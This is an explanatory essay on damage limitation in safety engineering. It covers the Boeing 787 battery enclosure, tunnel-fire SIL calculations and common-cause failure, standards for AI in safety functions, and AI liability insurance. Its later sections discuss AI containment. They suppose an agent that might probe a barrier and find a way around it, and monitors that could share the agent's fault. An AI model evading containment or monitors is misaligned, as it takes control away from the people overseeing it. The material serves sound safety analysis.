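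Using industrial cells for the comparison was probably a bigger mistake. They had different active ingredients from the 787's cells and did not go through repeated changes of altitude. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing how the two kinds of cell would be used. More years of data from the industrial cells would not have corrected for these differences, even though the estimate would have looked more precise.

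### The first damage limit

Boeing also underestimated the severity of a failure. Aviation regulators allow a "hazardous" event at most once in 10 million flight hours and a "catastrophic" one at most once in a billion. Boeing classed a battery that vented smoke as hazardous and a battery that caught fire as catastrophic. It believed that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it tried to prevent fires by requiring safeguards that would make overcharging a one-in-a-billion event. For a short circuit inside a cell, the original certification already relied on limiting the damage, because Boeing assumed that only that cell would vent, without fire, and that the airplane's ventilation would remove the smoke.

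The evidence for that limit was weak. In 2006, GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell of a prototype battery. The cell smoked, but its neighbors did not vent. Unlike the batteries on the airplane, the prototype had no ground wire, and the test did not use the battery's maximum allowed operating temperature. After the failures, investigators repeated the test under several conditions.

| Investigator | Ground wire | Temperature | Did the runaway spread? |
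|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes | 52–57°F | No |
| NTSB | No | 158°F | Yes, to all eight cells |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 158°F | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 86°F | No |

The Japanese investigators blamed the missing ground wire for the misleading 2006 result. The American tests suggest that temperature matters too. In either case, a single test could easily fail to show the spread.

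The ventilation failed in Boston as well. Its valves needed electricity, which only the APU was supplying at the time. When the battery failed, the APU shut down, the valves lost power and the smoke stayed inside. The ventilation therefore lacked the independence that a barrier on a bow-tie diagram needs.

### Three layers of protection

In the directive that returned the 787 to service, the FAA (2013) acknowledged that neither investigation had determined the cause. The directive required changes in three layers, costing about $465,000 per airplane.

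| Purpose | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cell failures | Electrical insulation around each cell, locking nuts on the terminals, better drainage, a narrower voltage range, stricter manufacturing and acceptance tests | Lower likelihood |
| Less spread between cells | More insulation between cells, heat-resistant sleeves on the wiring, vents in the battery case | Lower likelihood of losing the whole battery, and lower severity when one cell fails |
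| Containment | A sealed stainless steel enclosure, with a titanium duct to the outside of the airplane | Lower severity |

The insulation between cells counts as prevention if the bow-tie diagram is centered on a battery fire, but as damage limitation if it is centered on the failure of one cell.

The measures against cell failure were educated guesses. Boeing and the FAA tried to address every cause they thought possible, but the real one might not have been among them. The enclosure works whatever starts the runaway, because the pressure breaks a metal disc between the enclosure and the duct, and the gas leaves the airplane. The disc needs no electricity, sensor or pilot, so it would still have worked in Boston after the APU shut down.

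### Testing the enclosure

FAA specialists observed Boeing's tests before the agency approved the new system on April 19. The NTSB's final report includes few details of how Boeing tested the enclosure, but the NTSB judged Boeing's description of the certification tests consistent with the NTSB's recommendations. Under those recommendations, a manufacturer forces one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it would be on the airplane and under the conditions that produce the worst outcome. The manufacturer must then show that the installation handles any spread to other cells and any release of liquid, fire or debris. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Boeing spent more than 100,000 hours preparing, running and analyzing tests of the modifications. Ray Conner, who ran Boeing's commercial airplane business, said that the enclosure left "no possibility of fire" even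 if a battery failed.

Tests like these can provide better evidence about how severe a battery failure would be than anyone could have obtained about how likely it was. Boeing would have needed about 30 million flight hours without any venting to show with 95% confidence that batteries vent no more than once in 10 million hours. But an engineer can start a thermal runaway on purpose and see whether the box contains it.

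The 2006 nail test was also a deliberate failure, but its result was misleading. It was meant to show whether thermal runaway would spread from one cell to the others, which turned out to depend on the conditions. Boeing designed the enclosure on the assumption that runaway would spread to all eight cells, so its engineers needed to know only the maximum heat, gas and pressure the cells could produce, which is limited by the battery's size and chemistry.

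Even so, no feasible number of tests could show statistically that the enclosure is reliable enough. Suppose batteries kept venting at the January 2013 rate and every uncontained venting were catastrophic. To meet the limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours, the enclosure could fail in only about one venting in 39,000. Confidence in that level of reliability has to come from the margin between what the battery can release and what the enclosure can withstand. Prevention still helps, because if ventings were ten times rarer, the enclosure could fail in about one venting in 3,900 and still meet the limit.

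### The failure at Narita

On January 14, 2014, a battery with the new design failed on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita airport, near Tokyo. A mechanic saw smoke outside the airplane. One cell had vented, but the other seven still produced a normal voltage. The Japan Transport Safety Board reported that the gas had left through the duct and that no electrolyte had escaped into the cabin.

This is good evidence that the duct works and some evidence that the insulation between cells works. It is weaker evidence that the enclosure can survive its worst case, because seven of the eight cells never went into runaway.

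The event also showed that batteries were still failing. By then the fleet had flown about 250,000 hours, so there had been one venting in the roughly 200,000 hours since the grounding. That rate is much lower than the two in 52,000 hours before the grounding, but still about 50 times Boeing's original estimate. With so few events, the improvement could be luck. If the changes had made no difference, there would still have been about an 11% chance of at least two of the three ventings falling in the first 52,000 hours.

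Containment also preserved evidence. The heat in Boston had destroyed much of the evidence about what started the short circuit. At Narita, investigators could dismantle the undamaged cells, where they found wrinkles in an electrode and a steel particle, though GS Yuasa suggested that the particle had got in during the dismantling.

### What the investigators concluded

The Japanese investigation ended in September 2014 and the American one in November. Both attributed the failures to a short circuit inside a cell, but neither could explain what caused it. The Japan Transport Safety Board considered deposits of lithium metal, stray metal particles and a damaged separator as possible causes. It noted that all three failures had happened in January and suspected that charging in the cold had contributed. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could leave wrinkles and debris in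 the cells, and that the company's inspections could not reliably detect them.

The NTSB mainly criticized the certification. Boeing had assumed that a short circuit would affect only one cell, but in its safety assessment it did not state this assumption explicitly, justify it, or consider what would happen if it was wrong. The FAA did not notice these omissions and never required a thermal runaway test. These findings are hard to reconcile with the conclusion a joint team from Boeing and the FAA had reached eight months earlier, that the 787 "was soundly designed".

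An industry guideline from the time of the certification suggested that a manufacturer could handle doubtful assumptions by showing that the design "limits or bounds the achievable consequences of an assumption error". The enclosure does this for the assumption about spread, and Boeing could have included it from the start.

### Was it reasonable to let the 787 fly?

The case for accepting the fix is that Boeing could determine the worst a battery could do without knowing the cause of the failures. Boeing had built and tested a barrier for that worst case, and the barrier worked without power or human help. The airplane could also fly without the main battery, which is only a backup in normal flight because each engine drives two generators and the auxiliary power unit drives two more.

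The aviation journalist Christine Negroni objected in 2014 that the battery system was still behaving in ways its designers had not expected. She quoted Norihiro Goto, the chairman of the Japanese board, as saying, "Maybe we have not found the cause but we have a workable solution." Her objection is a good reason to doubt the measures meant to prevent cell failures, but it is a reason to doubt the enclosure only if the unexpected behavior could release more heat or gas than Boeing had allowed for.

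Ladkin (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, was astonished that the regulator had apparently not expected a battery of this size to release its energy so quickly. His criticism concerns the original certification, but it also gives reason to question the fix, because the company and regulator that had missed the danger also decided that the enclosure was good enough. By then, however, they knew what to test for, and the later failure at Narita provided some evidence from outside the laboratory.

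The most serious objection is that the enclosure contains the fire but cannot restore the battery's backup power. When a cell vents, a switch inside the battery tends to open and disconnect it from the airplane. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought this was very unlikely to happen while the generators were also out, but warned that the situation would be grave if it did, and asked the FAA to assess the risk.

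The two failures may not be independent, either. When the NTSB simulated repeated APU starts, part of one cell reached 315°F, hot enough to melt the separator. An emergency that requires the APU battery could therefore make that battery more likely to fail. The main battery carries much smaller currents, so this is less of a concern there.

On balance, the evidence supported the decision well for fire and less well for the loss of backup power. Work on prevention also continued alongside containment. Japanese airlines monitored the batteries in flight and inspected a random sample, and the Japanese board asked for the search for the cause to continue.

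### Would an unexplained AI failure have the same support?

Suppose an AI shopping assistant starts placing bizarre orders and its developer cannot find out why. If the assistant can pay only with a prepaid card holding $100, it can spend at most $100, whatever the cause. The developer can test the limit by having the assistant attempt a $101 order. The card issuer will refuse the payment whether or not the assistant cooperates, and the user can still shop without the assistant. The developer could reasonably keep it running while investigating.

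But the card limits only spending. If the assistant can also read the user's email, it might forward a private message to a stranger. The $100 limit would not protect against that, just as the steel enclosure does not protect against a loss of power.

Of the things that supported containment of the 787 battery, AI is most likely to lack a known worst case. Boeing didn't know why the batteries failed, so it was unsure how often they would fail, but their size and chemistry limited how bad a failure could be. With an unexplained fault in an AI agent, both the frequency and the severity of failures are uncertain, because the same fault might cause strange purchases one day and deleted files the next. The harm depends on what the agent can access, so a worst-case estimate based on its last failure may be far too low.

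Testing containment is also less conclusive for AI because a capable agent, unlike a burning battery, may look for weak points in a barrier and find a way around it. Other AI safeguards resemble the ventilation in Boston. For example, if a second copy of the same model monitors the agent, the unknown fault may affect both. A computer with no network connection is closer to the steel box, but many agents need a connection to do their work.

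Doing without the system may also be harder. A shopper can easily stop using an assistant, but an ambulance service that uses AI to dispatch crews needs another way to dispatch them before it can switch the system off.

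## Fire in a road tunnel and the functional-safety standards

The steel box around the 787's battery works without power or anyone's help, but most damage limitation depends on equipment or people responding. When a truck catches fire in a road tunnel, a detector must sense the heat, a controller must start the fans and drivers must leave their cars. A tunnel operator that accepts that some fires will happen therefore has to decide how reliable each part of the response must be. Engineers call this work functional safety, because people's safety depends on equipment functioning correctly.

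The main functional-safety standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment. The current edition dates from April 2010 (IEC, 2010). The standard applies to any industry, but some industries have their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61511 for "the process industry sector" (IEC, 2026), which includes chemical plants and oil refineries.

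### Safety functions and integrity levels

A safety function is an action, such as extracting smoke during a fire, that a protective system must perform to protect people from a particular event. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when the event happens. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | PFD | Fails at most |
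|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | once in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | once in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | once in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | once in 10,000 demands |

A safety integrity level (SIL) ties both the target failure probability and the rigor of development to the consequences of a dangerous failure, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. A higher level usually means stricter engineering and maintenance as well as better hardware.

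Maintenance matters because protective equipment can break unnoticed. A fan that runs only during fires may stay broken until the next test. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and staff test the fan at intervals of τ, a fault has existed for half an interval on average when they find it, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about λτ/2. A fan that breaks once in 50 years has a PFD of 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.0008 with monthly ones. IEC 61508 uses the PFD for functions that face at most one demand a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for functions that face more.

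### How severity sets the required level

The simplest way to choose a SIL is a risk graph, a chart that the analyst follows by answering how bad the consequence would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether they could avoid the harm once it began, and how likely the unwanted event is. Milder answers lead to a lower SIL, so an engineer who reduces the consequence can usually justify a less reliable safety function. Risk graphs are quick, but Jahanian objects that different assessors reach different answers and that the chart cannot show how much protection each of several safeguards provides.

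Layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA, uses numbers instead. The analyst starts with the frequency of the event that sets off the accident and multiplies it by the PFD of each safeguard. If the result is above the tolerable frequency, dividing the tolerable frequency by the result gives the target PFD for a new safety function.

Suppose the level control on a tank of flammable liquid fails once in ten years, and the operator misses the resulting alarm one time in ten. The tank would overflow 0.01 times a year. If an overflow would probably kill someone, and the company tolerates that at most 0.00005 times a year, the tank needs an automatic shut-off valve with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 0.005, which is safety integrity level (SIL) 2. Now suppose the company builds a wall around the tank, so that an overflow causes only minor injuries, and it tolerates those at most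 0.0005 times a year. The valve can now have a PFD of up to 0.05, which is SIL 1.

The wall can replace some prevention only if it holds. With the cheaper valve, the tank overflows 0.0005 times a year, so the wall can fail in at most one overflow in ten if deaths are to stay within their limit. The wall must therefore provide the tenfold reduction in risk lost by choosing the cheaper valve, and the company needs evidence for it as good as it would have needed for the better valve.

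ISO 26262 similarly grades hazards in cars from A to D, with D the strictest, according to severity, exposure and whether the driver or others could avoid the harm. If a fault can occur in everyday driving and drivers cannot control it, the grade is D if the fault could well kill someone, C if it would cause severe injuries that people would probably survive, and B if the injuries would be light or moderate. The fault is equally likely in all three cases. However, engineers must assess the system without its own safety mechanisms, so a manufacturer cannot lower the grade by promising that those mechanisms will limit the harm. A delivery vehicle does get a lower grade if its motor cannot exceed walking pace.

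These methods can also encourage engineers to think about safety too late. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), written by a British industry group, describes a habit of designing a plant with too little safety and then working out which instrumented functions will make it safe enough. The group doubts that this reduces risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as British law requires. The habit also leaves control engineers responsible for a hazard that the plant's designers could have removed.

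### A tunnel with 0.7 fires a year

Jahanian's case study is of a twin road tunnel six kilometers long. He adjusted its figures to protect a client's confidentiality but describes them as realistic. The tunnel has 0.7 fires a year, or one about every 17 months, and he takes this frequency as given. The safety functions he studies are on the right-hand side of the bow-tie diagram, so they can change only the consequences of a fire.

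The company that runs the tunnel sets a tolerable frequency for each band of harm, and harm in each band may happen ten times as often as harm in the next worse band.

| Outcome | Harm to people | Financial loss | Tolerable frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Deaths | $40m or more | 0.001 |
| Major | Permanent disabilities | $20m to $40m | 0.01 |
| Moderate | Hospital treatment | $5m to $20m | 0.1 |
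| Minor | Medical treatment | $0.5m to $5m | 1 |
| Insignificant | First aid | $0.5m or less | 10 |

Five functions limit the damage: automatic and manual fire suppression, automatic and manual smoke extraction, and emergency evacuation. They draw on ten subsystems, two of which are people. The next table gives the probabilities Jahanian starts with.

| Subsystem | Chance of failure | Functions that need it |
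|---|---|---|
| Heat detector | 0.025 | Automatic suppression, automatic extraction |
| Fire detection panel | 0.02 | Both kinds of suppression, automatic extraction |
| Cameras with image-processing software | 0.05 | Manual suppression |
| Plant control system | 0.02 | Manual suppression, both kinds of extraction, evacuation |
| Tunnel operator | 0.1 | Manual suppression, manual extraction, evacuation |
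| Operator's computer system | 0.0007 | Manual suppression, manual extraction, evacuation |
| Suppression equipment | 0.04 | Both kinds of suppression |
| Ventilation fans | 0.035 | Both kinds of extraction |
| Exit lights and signs | 0.02 | Evacuation |
| Drivers and passengers | 0.2 | Evacuation |

A function works only if all its subsystems work, and the severity of a fire depends on which functions fail. A fire is catastrophic if evacuation and both kinds of smoke extraction fail, because people are trapped in smoke. It is major if evacuation and both kinds of suppression fail but some smoke extraction works. It is moderate if suppression fails but everyone gets out. Any other fire is minor. The study counts no fire as insignificant.

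Jahanian calculates how reliable automatic smoke extraction must be. He starts with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.1, the highest value that counts as SIL 1, and divides it among the detector, the panel, the control system and the fans in proportions based on experience. He then improves those four parts until every outcome is within its limit, at a PFD of 0.004.

| Outcome | Tolerable per year | At a PFD of 0.1 | At a PFD of 0.004 |
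|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.000975 |
| Major | 0.01 | 0.0103 | 0.00834 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.0292 | 0.0201 |
| Minor | 1 | 0.636 | 0.671 |

A PFD of 0.004 is within SIL 2. The share of fires that become catastrophes falls from one in 29 to about one in 720. To meet the same limit with the original equipment, the company would have had to cut fires from 0.7 a year to 0.029, or one in 34 years. It could hardly do that because it does not control the vehicles entering its tunnel, so relying on damage limitation is reasonable here.

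The design has almost no margin, though. The rate of catastrophes would exceed its limit if fires became 3% more frequent. It would also exceed the limit, rising to 0.00106, if drivers and passengers failed to evacuate in 30% of fires instead of 20%. The 20% figure is probably the least certain number in the table. Preventing a few fires would therefore still help protect against errors in the estimates.

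The separate limits also matter because the weaker equipment would pass a test based only on total losses. Suppose the company used the midpoint of each dollar range and $40m for a catastrophe. Expected losses would be $3.4m a year, below the tolerable total of $6.8m, even though catastrophes would be 24 times as frequent as their limit allows. The equipment would still pass if a catastrophe cost $150m. Much of the tolerable total comes from the ten insignificant events a year that the company would accept, but the tunnel has none of those.

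### Three safeguards that share a control system

A catastrophe requires automatic extraction, manual extraction and evacuation to fail together. At the starting values, their failure probabilities are 0.096, 0.149 and 0.309 respectively. Multiplying these by each other and by 0.7 fires a year gives 0.0031 catastrophes a year. The study's figure is 0.024, about eight times higher.

Multiplication is valid only if the three functions fail independently. Here they are subject to common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. When the plant control system fails, as it does in 2% of fires, all three functions fail. That alone accounts for 0.014 catastrophes a year, more than four times the total from multiplying. The shared fans add 0.0071, from fires in which both kinds of extraction and the evacuation fail. The remaining 0.0030 comes from fires in which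 the detector or panel fails and so does the operator or the operator's computer.

The mistake would have changed the design, because an analyst who multiplied the three probabilities would conclude that automatic extraction needs a PFD of only 0.04 (SIL 1) to meet the catastrophe limit. The true rate at that PFD would be about 0.0097 catastrophes a year, nearly ten times the limit. The error persists with better equipment, since at Jahanian's final PFD of 0.004, multiplication gives 0.000085 catastrophes a year, which is more than eleven times too low.

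The calculation also shows where spending would help. If the detector, panel and fans never failed, but the control system still failed in 2% of fires, catastrophes would remain at least 14 times too frequent. Giving the evacuation system a separate controller, no more reliable than the first, would reduce catastrophes from 0.024 to 0.0147 a year. For the next edition of IEC 61508, IEC lists new requirements on common-cause failures among the changes to Part 2, which covers hardware.

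### Why methods made for prevention fit damage limitation badly

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the layers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs), so it would repeat this error unless the analyst noticed the shared parts. Its rules require the layers to be independent of each other and of whatever started the accident. Preventive safeguards can often meet that requirement, since a shut-off valve and a pressure relief valve may share nothing. Measures that limit damage more often depend on the same control room, the same power supply and the same few people.

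LOPA also assumes a single outcome. A preventive function either stops the overflow or doesn't, and it doesn't change the consequences of an overflow, so one tolerable frequency is enough. A tunnel fire has several possible outcomes, and each function changes their probabilities. For both reasons, the International Society of Automation advises against using LOPA for fire and gas systems. It recommends event trees, which start from the fire and branch at each safeguard, but these also require the branches to be independent.

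Jahanian solves this by analysing the subsystems, which he assumes to be independent, rather than the functions. Each of the ten subsystems either works or fails, so there are 1,024 possible combinations. For each combination, a spreadsheet calculates how often a fire would occur with the subsystems in that state, which functions would work and what the outcome would be. It then adds up the frequencies for each outcome. This method accounts for subsystems that functions share, as long as the analyst has listed the sharing.

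The method cannot account for shared components that nobody has listed. A fire that burned through a power cable might disable the fans, the exit signs and the controller at once, although the method treats them as separate. The fire would then have disabled the safeguards against it, which is why the bow-tie rules require a barrier to be independent of the event it responds to. It is more reasonable to assume independence between subsystems than between functions, but someone still has to check the assumption.

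### Grading a partial success

Smoke extraction can also partly work. If only some of the fans run, the tunnel fills with smoke more slowly than if none did, and more people escape. A PFD cannot represent this because it counts every outcome as either a success or a failure, so the analyst has to choose where to draw the line.

Jahanian gives the example of a ventilation damper made of several louvres, which counts as open if at least 60% of the louvres open. The 60% threshold matters a great deal. Suppose the damper has ten louvres, and each independently sticks shut 5% of the time.

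| Louvres that must open | PFD | Level, judged by the PFD alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | None |
| 9 | 0.086 | SIL 1 |
| 8 | 0.012 | SIL 1 |
| 7 | 0.0010 | SIL 2 |
| 6 | 0.00006 | SIL 4 |

The same damper can get any grade from none to the highest, depending on how many louvres must open. To justify a threshold, an engineer has to know how much smoke passes through six louvres and how long people can survive in the smoke that remains. The bottom row also assumes that the louvres fail independently. If one motor opens them all and fails once in 200 demands, the PFD cannot be lower than 0.005, however few louvres must open.

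A function can work as designed and still achieve little. Firefighters may arrive fully equipped but too late to stop a fire spreading from one fuel tank to the next. If detectors cover only 90% of the tunnel, a smoke-extraction function with a PFD of 0.004 will fail to respond to about 10% of fires, so in practice it performs no better than the weakest SIL 1 system. Some engineers therefore report the coverage and effectiveness of a damage-limiting function separately from its PFD. An operator that wants to spend less on prevention needs all three figures.

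### Can a learned component have a failure rate?

The tunnel calculation gives every part a probability of failure. That makes sense for fans, because they wear out. Nobody can predict when a particular fan will break, but a large number of them break at a steady rate. Software does not wear out. If a bug stops the fans when two alarms arrive in the same second, it will do so every time that happens and at no other time. Engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning one with a definite cause that they can remove only by changing how the system is designed, made or used.

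Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that methods built on random hardware failures are unsuitable for AI. On this view, measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and distracts engineers from the design faults that make software fail.

That is a good reason for caution, but software can still have a failure rate, because the fires are random even if its response to each one is fixed. A program that would respond wrongly to 2% of the fires it will meet can usefully be said to have a PFD of 0.02. The international guidance on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469, allows such estimates. India has adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the guidance, testing cannot give a hard upper bound on an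 AI system's error rate, but it can give a statistical confidence interval if the test data resemble what the system will meet in use.

That proviso is the main difficulty. To show with 95% confidence that a function has a PFD of no more than 0.004, an engineer needs about 750 demands without a failure, by the formula the 787's battery maker used. At 0.7 real fires a year, that would take more than 1,000 years. Engineers could simulate that many fires in an afternoon, but the results count only if the simulated fires are a representative sample of the tunnel's future fires. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) makes the same objection to testing image-recognition systems, because standard reliability tests assume a random or nearly random sample, and collecting a random sample of images is generally infeasible.

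Successive errors by a learned component also tend to have the same cause. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) models a neural network that looks for signs in camera images. The paper treats each miss as a random failure with a constant probability, although the network is deterministic and its worst case is to miss the sign consistently. If the network missed the sign in one image in ten at random, it would miss it in five successive images only once in 100,000 times. If glare causes the misses, it may well miss the sign in all five. Multiplying the probabilities would then be the same mistake as in the tunnel, because the glare is a common cause, as the shared control system was there.

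Records from real use would help, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that developers rarely record exposure, such as the number of tasks or hours of use, so incident counts cannot be converted into rates. The models and the tools around them also keep changing, so an incident-free record for last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

### Bounding a learned component with a simpler one

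TR 5469 first classifies AI components by two criteria, one of which is how well existing safety methods apply to them. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, such as a simple formula whose values they chose themselves. Class II needs additional methods, and no methods are yet known that would reduce the risk enough for Class III. A deep neural network is more likely to belong in Class II or III, although the software libraries that run it can belong in Class I.

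The other factor is how directly the component affects safety. Usage Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing such a system. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. Level D covers AI that engineers have separated from the function so that it cannot affect it, and the existing standards apply there whatever the AI's class.

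The tunnel's cameras have a modest but useful role. Their software raises the alarm when it recognizes a fire, a job that suits a neural network, and only manual suppression depends on them. If the cameras never worked, catastrophes would be no more frequent, major outcomes would rise only from 0.00834 to 0.00847 a year, and every outcome would stay within its limit. The company can therefore use the cameras without proving how often they fail. If it put a neural network in the plant control system instead, four of the five functions would depend on the network, and its PFD would have to be about 0.0008. To demonstrate that, the company would need about 3,700 representative fires without a failure.

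When a learned component does need a bigger role, TR 5469 favors a design that tolerates the component's failures over one that only improves the component's quality. One such design adds a monitor that detects suspicious inputs or outputs and then either switches to a simpler back-up or turns the equipment off. Another adds a supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, that lets the AI choose only within a range that conventional software has determined to be safe.

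Suppose a neural network runs the tunnel's fans to save electricity. A simple circuit could take over the fans and start smoke extraction whenever the heat detector trips. Engineers could test that circuit and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) without knowing how the network produces its commands. The circuit counts as damage limitation on a bow-tie diagram whose central event is a bad command from the network.

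*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies this idea to cars, proposing a verifiable monitor for their AI. Under ISO 26262, the monitor would serve as the safety mechanism, detecting a failure that the AI does not report and putting the car into a safe state. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the AI itself. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers use the two documents together, assigning some of the vehicle's safety requirements to the AI system.

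Bounding has several weaknesses, most of which TR 5469 acknowledges:

- If the safe range is too narrow, the AI just copies its supervisor, and there is no point in having it.
- Machines with momentum may not be able to stop before they leave the safe range, so the supervisor has to act early. Engineers can calculate how early, but the resulting limits tend to be cautious.
- A monitor may not recognize the failure. Neural networks can be confidently wrong, so a monitor that relies on the network's own confidence will miss some errors.
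- For highly complex decisions, a technical supervisor may not be feasible at all. The tunnel circuit works because "extract the smoke" is nearly always the right response to a fire. Nobody can write an equally short rule for the right response to an email.

Human supervision does not always make a system safer. In one of TR 5469's examples, an autonomous car is driving cautiously because of black ice. The driver cannot see the ice, does not understand why the car is being cautious and takes over, which makes an accident more likely.

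Two neural networks whose answers are compared can fail together, as the tunnel's three functions can, because networks trained on the same data may misread the same fire. TR 5469 suggests using different training data, sensors, hardware and development teams for each network. It also calls for evidence that the networks do not fail together, which is harder to provide than evidence about either one alone.

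### The next edition of the standard

TR 5469 is guidance. When it appeared, the established safety standards contained little about AI, and some prohibited its use. According to IEC (2026), the third edition of IEC 61508-1 clarifies how the standard applies to AI, and voting on it closed on November 13, 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

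The British Standards Institution (BSI) has published the draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Part 1 will apply on its own to Class I software, and together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, to Class II software. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing TS 22440, which will also cover the use of conventional safety functions to protect systems that contain AI. ISO/IEC registered the first part of TS 22440, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. The third part, a set of examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026.

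The draft scope of IEC 61508-1 does not list Class III software, although it allows a SIL for the hardware that runs such software. A company that used a Class III network to control its tunnel's fans could therefore claim a SIL under Part 1 for the computer that runs the network and for the simple circuit that overrides the network, but not for the network itself.

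## Insuring AI failures

Engineers use safety integrity levels to decide how rarely a protective system may fail. Property insurers also need to know what a fire would cost if the system did fail, so they make several loss estimates for the same building, each assuming that fewer protections work than the last. Liability insurers have no comparable estimates for AI, and many have moved to exclude AI from their policies.

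### Three loss estimates for one factory

The normal loss expectancy is the loss from a fire when every protection works. The probable maximum loss assumes that one important protection, usually the sprinklers, is out of order. The maximum foreseeable loss assumes that all the active protections (those that have to detect, move or respond) fail and that only passive barriers, such as walls and empty space, hold. Insurers define these terms differently, and their definitions of probable maximum loss vary most.

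Suppose a factory has a production hall worth $80m, including the income its owner would lose during rebuilding, and a warehouse worth $40m. A fire wall separates them. Both have sprinklers, and the town has a fire brigade. The table gives the losses from a fire that starts in the hall.

| Estimate | What works | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal loss expectancy | Sprinklers, fire brigade, fire wall | $1m |
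| Probable maximum loss | Fire brigade, fire wall | $25m |
| Maximum foreseeable loss | Fire wall | $80m |
| Total loss | Nothing | $120m |

If the hall has a fire once in 50 years, the sprinklers fail in one fire in 20, and the fire brigade then arrives too late one time in 10, the expected loss is about $49,500 a year. Fires that destroy the hall happen once in 10,000 years and account for only a sixth of that loss.

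The insurer sets its premium mainly from the expected loss, but it uses the maximum foreseeable loss to decide how much of the risk to keep. An insurer with $200m of capital that refuses to lose more than a tenth of it in one fire would pay the first $20m itself and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, for the other $60m. An insurer that looked only at the $1m figure would buy no reinsurance. That decision would probably seem right for centuries, because a fire costing more than $20m happens only once in 1,000 years.

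An insurer has reason to assume that the sprinklers fail, even though they work 19 times out of 20. An insurer with 1,000 such factories should expect 20 fires a year, and the sprinklers will fail in about one of them, although most factory owners never see this happen. A fire and a sprinkler failure can also have a common cause, such as an explosion that starts the fire and breaks the pipes.

Suppose the owner cuts a hole in the fire wall for a conveyor belt and fits a door that closes when it detects smoke. If the door fails one time in ten, the expected loss rises by only $400 a year. But the wall now depends on an active protection, so a strict insurer would raise its estimate of the maximum foreseeable loss to $120m and would need another $40m of reinsurance.

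The same test works for an AI agent. A human reviewer, a second model that monitors the agent and a filter on its output are all active protections. Withholding a password from the agent is closer to a fire wall. A company that wants to rely on damage limitation can ask what the agent could do if all the active protections failed, and whether the company could afford the loss.

### Accumulation

An insurer can usually survive a mistake about one factory. It may not survive accumulation, in which a single event causes many insured losses.

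Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that each use an AI agent for customer service, and each business has a 1% chance a year of a $1m claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100m a year, with a standard deviation of about $10m. With $150m available, it would almost never run short. Now suppose that a tenth of each business's risk comes from a possible flaw in a model they all use. The average is still about $100m, but about once in 1,000 years the flaw causes all 10,000 businesses to claim at once, and the insurer owes $10bn.

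A $1m limit on each policy does not solve the problem of one model's failure causing claims from many customers at once, because no individual claim is larger than usual. Selling more policies makes the problem worse, although it would make claims easier to predict if they were independent. The insurer has to limit how many of its customers depend on the same model, buy reinsurance, or exclude such failures from coverage.

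Accumulation is a serious concern in insuring AI because many businesses rely on a few developers. Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told Reinsurance News that insurers depend on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools" and might face losses they could not quantify if AI caused widespread disruption. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports four loss scenarios from the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM: payment fraud using a deepfake, an AI-related data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. The outage is the clearest case of accumulation because it would hit all the provider's customers at once.

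### What insurers covered in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that in late 2025 brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by then, such as those from copyright violations or false statements by a model. Where a contract is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder. Catastrophes were already largely uninsured, because policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit the payment for any one claim.

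In January 2026, American insurers gained standard wording for excluding generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. ISO, owned by the data company Verisk, writes model forms for much of the industry. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them.

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
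|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a business's products or completed work |

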